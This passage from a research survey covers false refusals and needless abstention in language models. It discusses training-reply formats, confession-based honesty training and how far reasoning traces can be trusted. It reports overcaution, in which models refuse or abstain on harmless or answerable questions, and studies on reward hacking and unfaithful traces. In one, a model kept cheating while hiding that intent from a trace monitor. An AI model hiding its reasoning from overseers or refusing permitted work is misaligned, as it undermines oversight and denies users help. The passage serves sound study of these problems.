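| Form of the training replies | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
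| Rationale, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock sentence greatly reduced false refusals but slightly increased compliance on one of the harmful sets. The increase was somewhat larger for Mistral 7B, whose compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6%. On four tests designed to get around safety training, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those also trained on the stock sentence.

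The polite opening was nearly as harmful as the refusal, even though it contains no refusal. This suggests that much of the problem comes from attaching the same opening to every dangerous request. The model can then learn to produce that opening, and the warning that follows it, whenever a request contains a risky word.

Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock sentence only to replies to requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or 90% when they chose other words. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also to 42% with each of the other four words. Each figure comes from only 50 requests.

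These experiments concern safety refusals, and the result has not been tested on abstention for lack of knowledge. The same result seems plausible there, because "I don't know" is also a short reply that fits any question, and Rath found that varying the reply format largely prevented needless abstention in a small model. In training, a developer could replace "I don't know" with a reply specific to the question, such as "I know that Kalai works at OpenAI, but not when he was born." The model would still need labels based on its own accuracy. Otherwise, it could learn to write specific excuses for questions it can answer.

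### What developers ask models to disclose

A rationale without a refusal can leave the user unsure whether the model has declined. Kim and Kim's model responded to a question about how to blow up a house with a warning that doing so is illegal and dangerous, but it did not state that it would not help. This fits poorly with developers' published norms. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the model should be open about declining, though it need not always explain why. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also calls for openness about a full or partial refusal without requiring a detailed justification. Putting the refusal after the rationale would satisfy both, and in Kim and Kim's experiment it kept much of the reduction in false refusals.

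These norms require a model to disclose that it declined, which is easier to grade than its reason for declining. Developers can still collect reasons privately, for example with refusal tokens that users never see. The Model Spec also ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Like annotators' rankings, this order doesn't set a threshold for when to answer.

### Rewarding honest self-reports

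In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have the model write a confession after it replies, saying whether it followed its instructions and listing any failures. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the reward for the original reply does not change, so the model is not penalized for admitting a failure. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way. On average across their tests, it broke the rules and then failed to admit it about 4% of the time.

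The most useful confession about an abstention would be a prediction the developer can test. After "I don't know", the model could state the probability $q$ that it would have answered correctly if forced. The developer would then sample a forced answer and grade $q$ with the Brier score. Suppose the model says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Mauritania and reports $q=0.9$. If about 90% of its forced answers are correct, the developer has found a needless abstention that the model's own estimate can identify.

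Asking whether the model declined because of the "Unknown" option would be less informative, since the grader doesn't know whether it did. She could reward an answer only for seeming plausible, and the model could learn to give such answers. Confessions also require extra text and grading for every reply. They leave the reward for the original reply unchanged, so they reveal needless abstention without directly reducing it. A model could accurately report $q=0.9$ and still decline, so the developer would have to use the report in a separate step, such as an external threshold or new training labels.

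### Showing graders the reasoning trace

A model writes its reasoning trace before its reply, so the trace might contain the cause of an abstention. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested whether the trace affects safety refusals in four models. For the same prompt, some traces led to refusal and others to compliance. With the trace held constant, the outcome varied much less, which shows that the trace influences whether the model refuses.

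A reasoning trace can influence a reply and still omit something that caused the reply. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. An "Unknown" option is also a cue in the prompt, and a model that responds to it may be just as unlikely to mention it.

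Traces were not a reliable guide to ability in Ling and colleagues' experiment either. A separate classifier extracted a conclusion from each trace that ended in a needless "Unknown". It found the correct answer in 40.6% of these traces and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A careful person might read the traces more accurately, but checking long proofs takes time, and a trace may contain no usable answer. The forced reruns were better evidence that the models could solve some of these puzzles.

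Rewarding or penalising a model for what its trace contains can make the trace less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised traces that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its traces no longer revealed the intention. Similarly, if graders accepted an abstention only when the trace described a failed attempt, a model could learn to write failed attempts at questions it can answer.

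*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards a more limited part of the trace. The model first states whether the question is answerable, and the reward encourages a final reply that matches this judgment. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and abstain. The method targets reasoning models that notice missing information but answer anyway.

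The method suits questions with missing information better than questions that are just difficult. A model may have to work on a hard problem before it can judge whether it can solve it, so a rule that ends the reasoning the first time the model judges that it can't answer could make it abstain needlessly. A model could also earn the reward for consistency by choosing its reply first and writing a judgment to match. The grader can prevent this only by checking the judgment against something outside the reasoning trace, such as a label for whether the question has an answer or a sample answer the model gives when required to.
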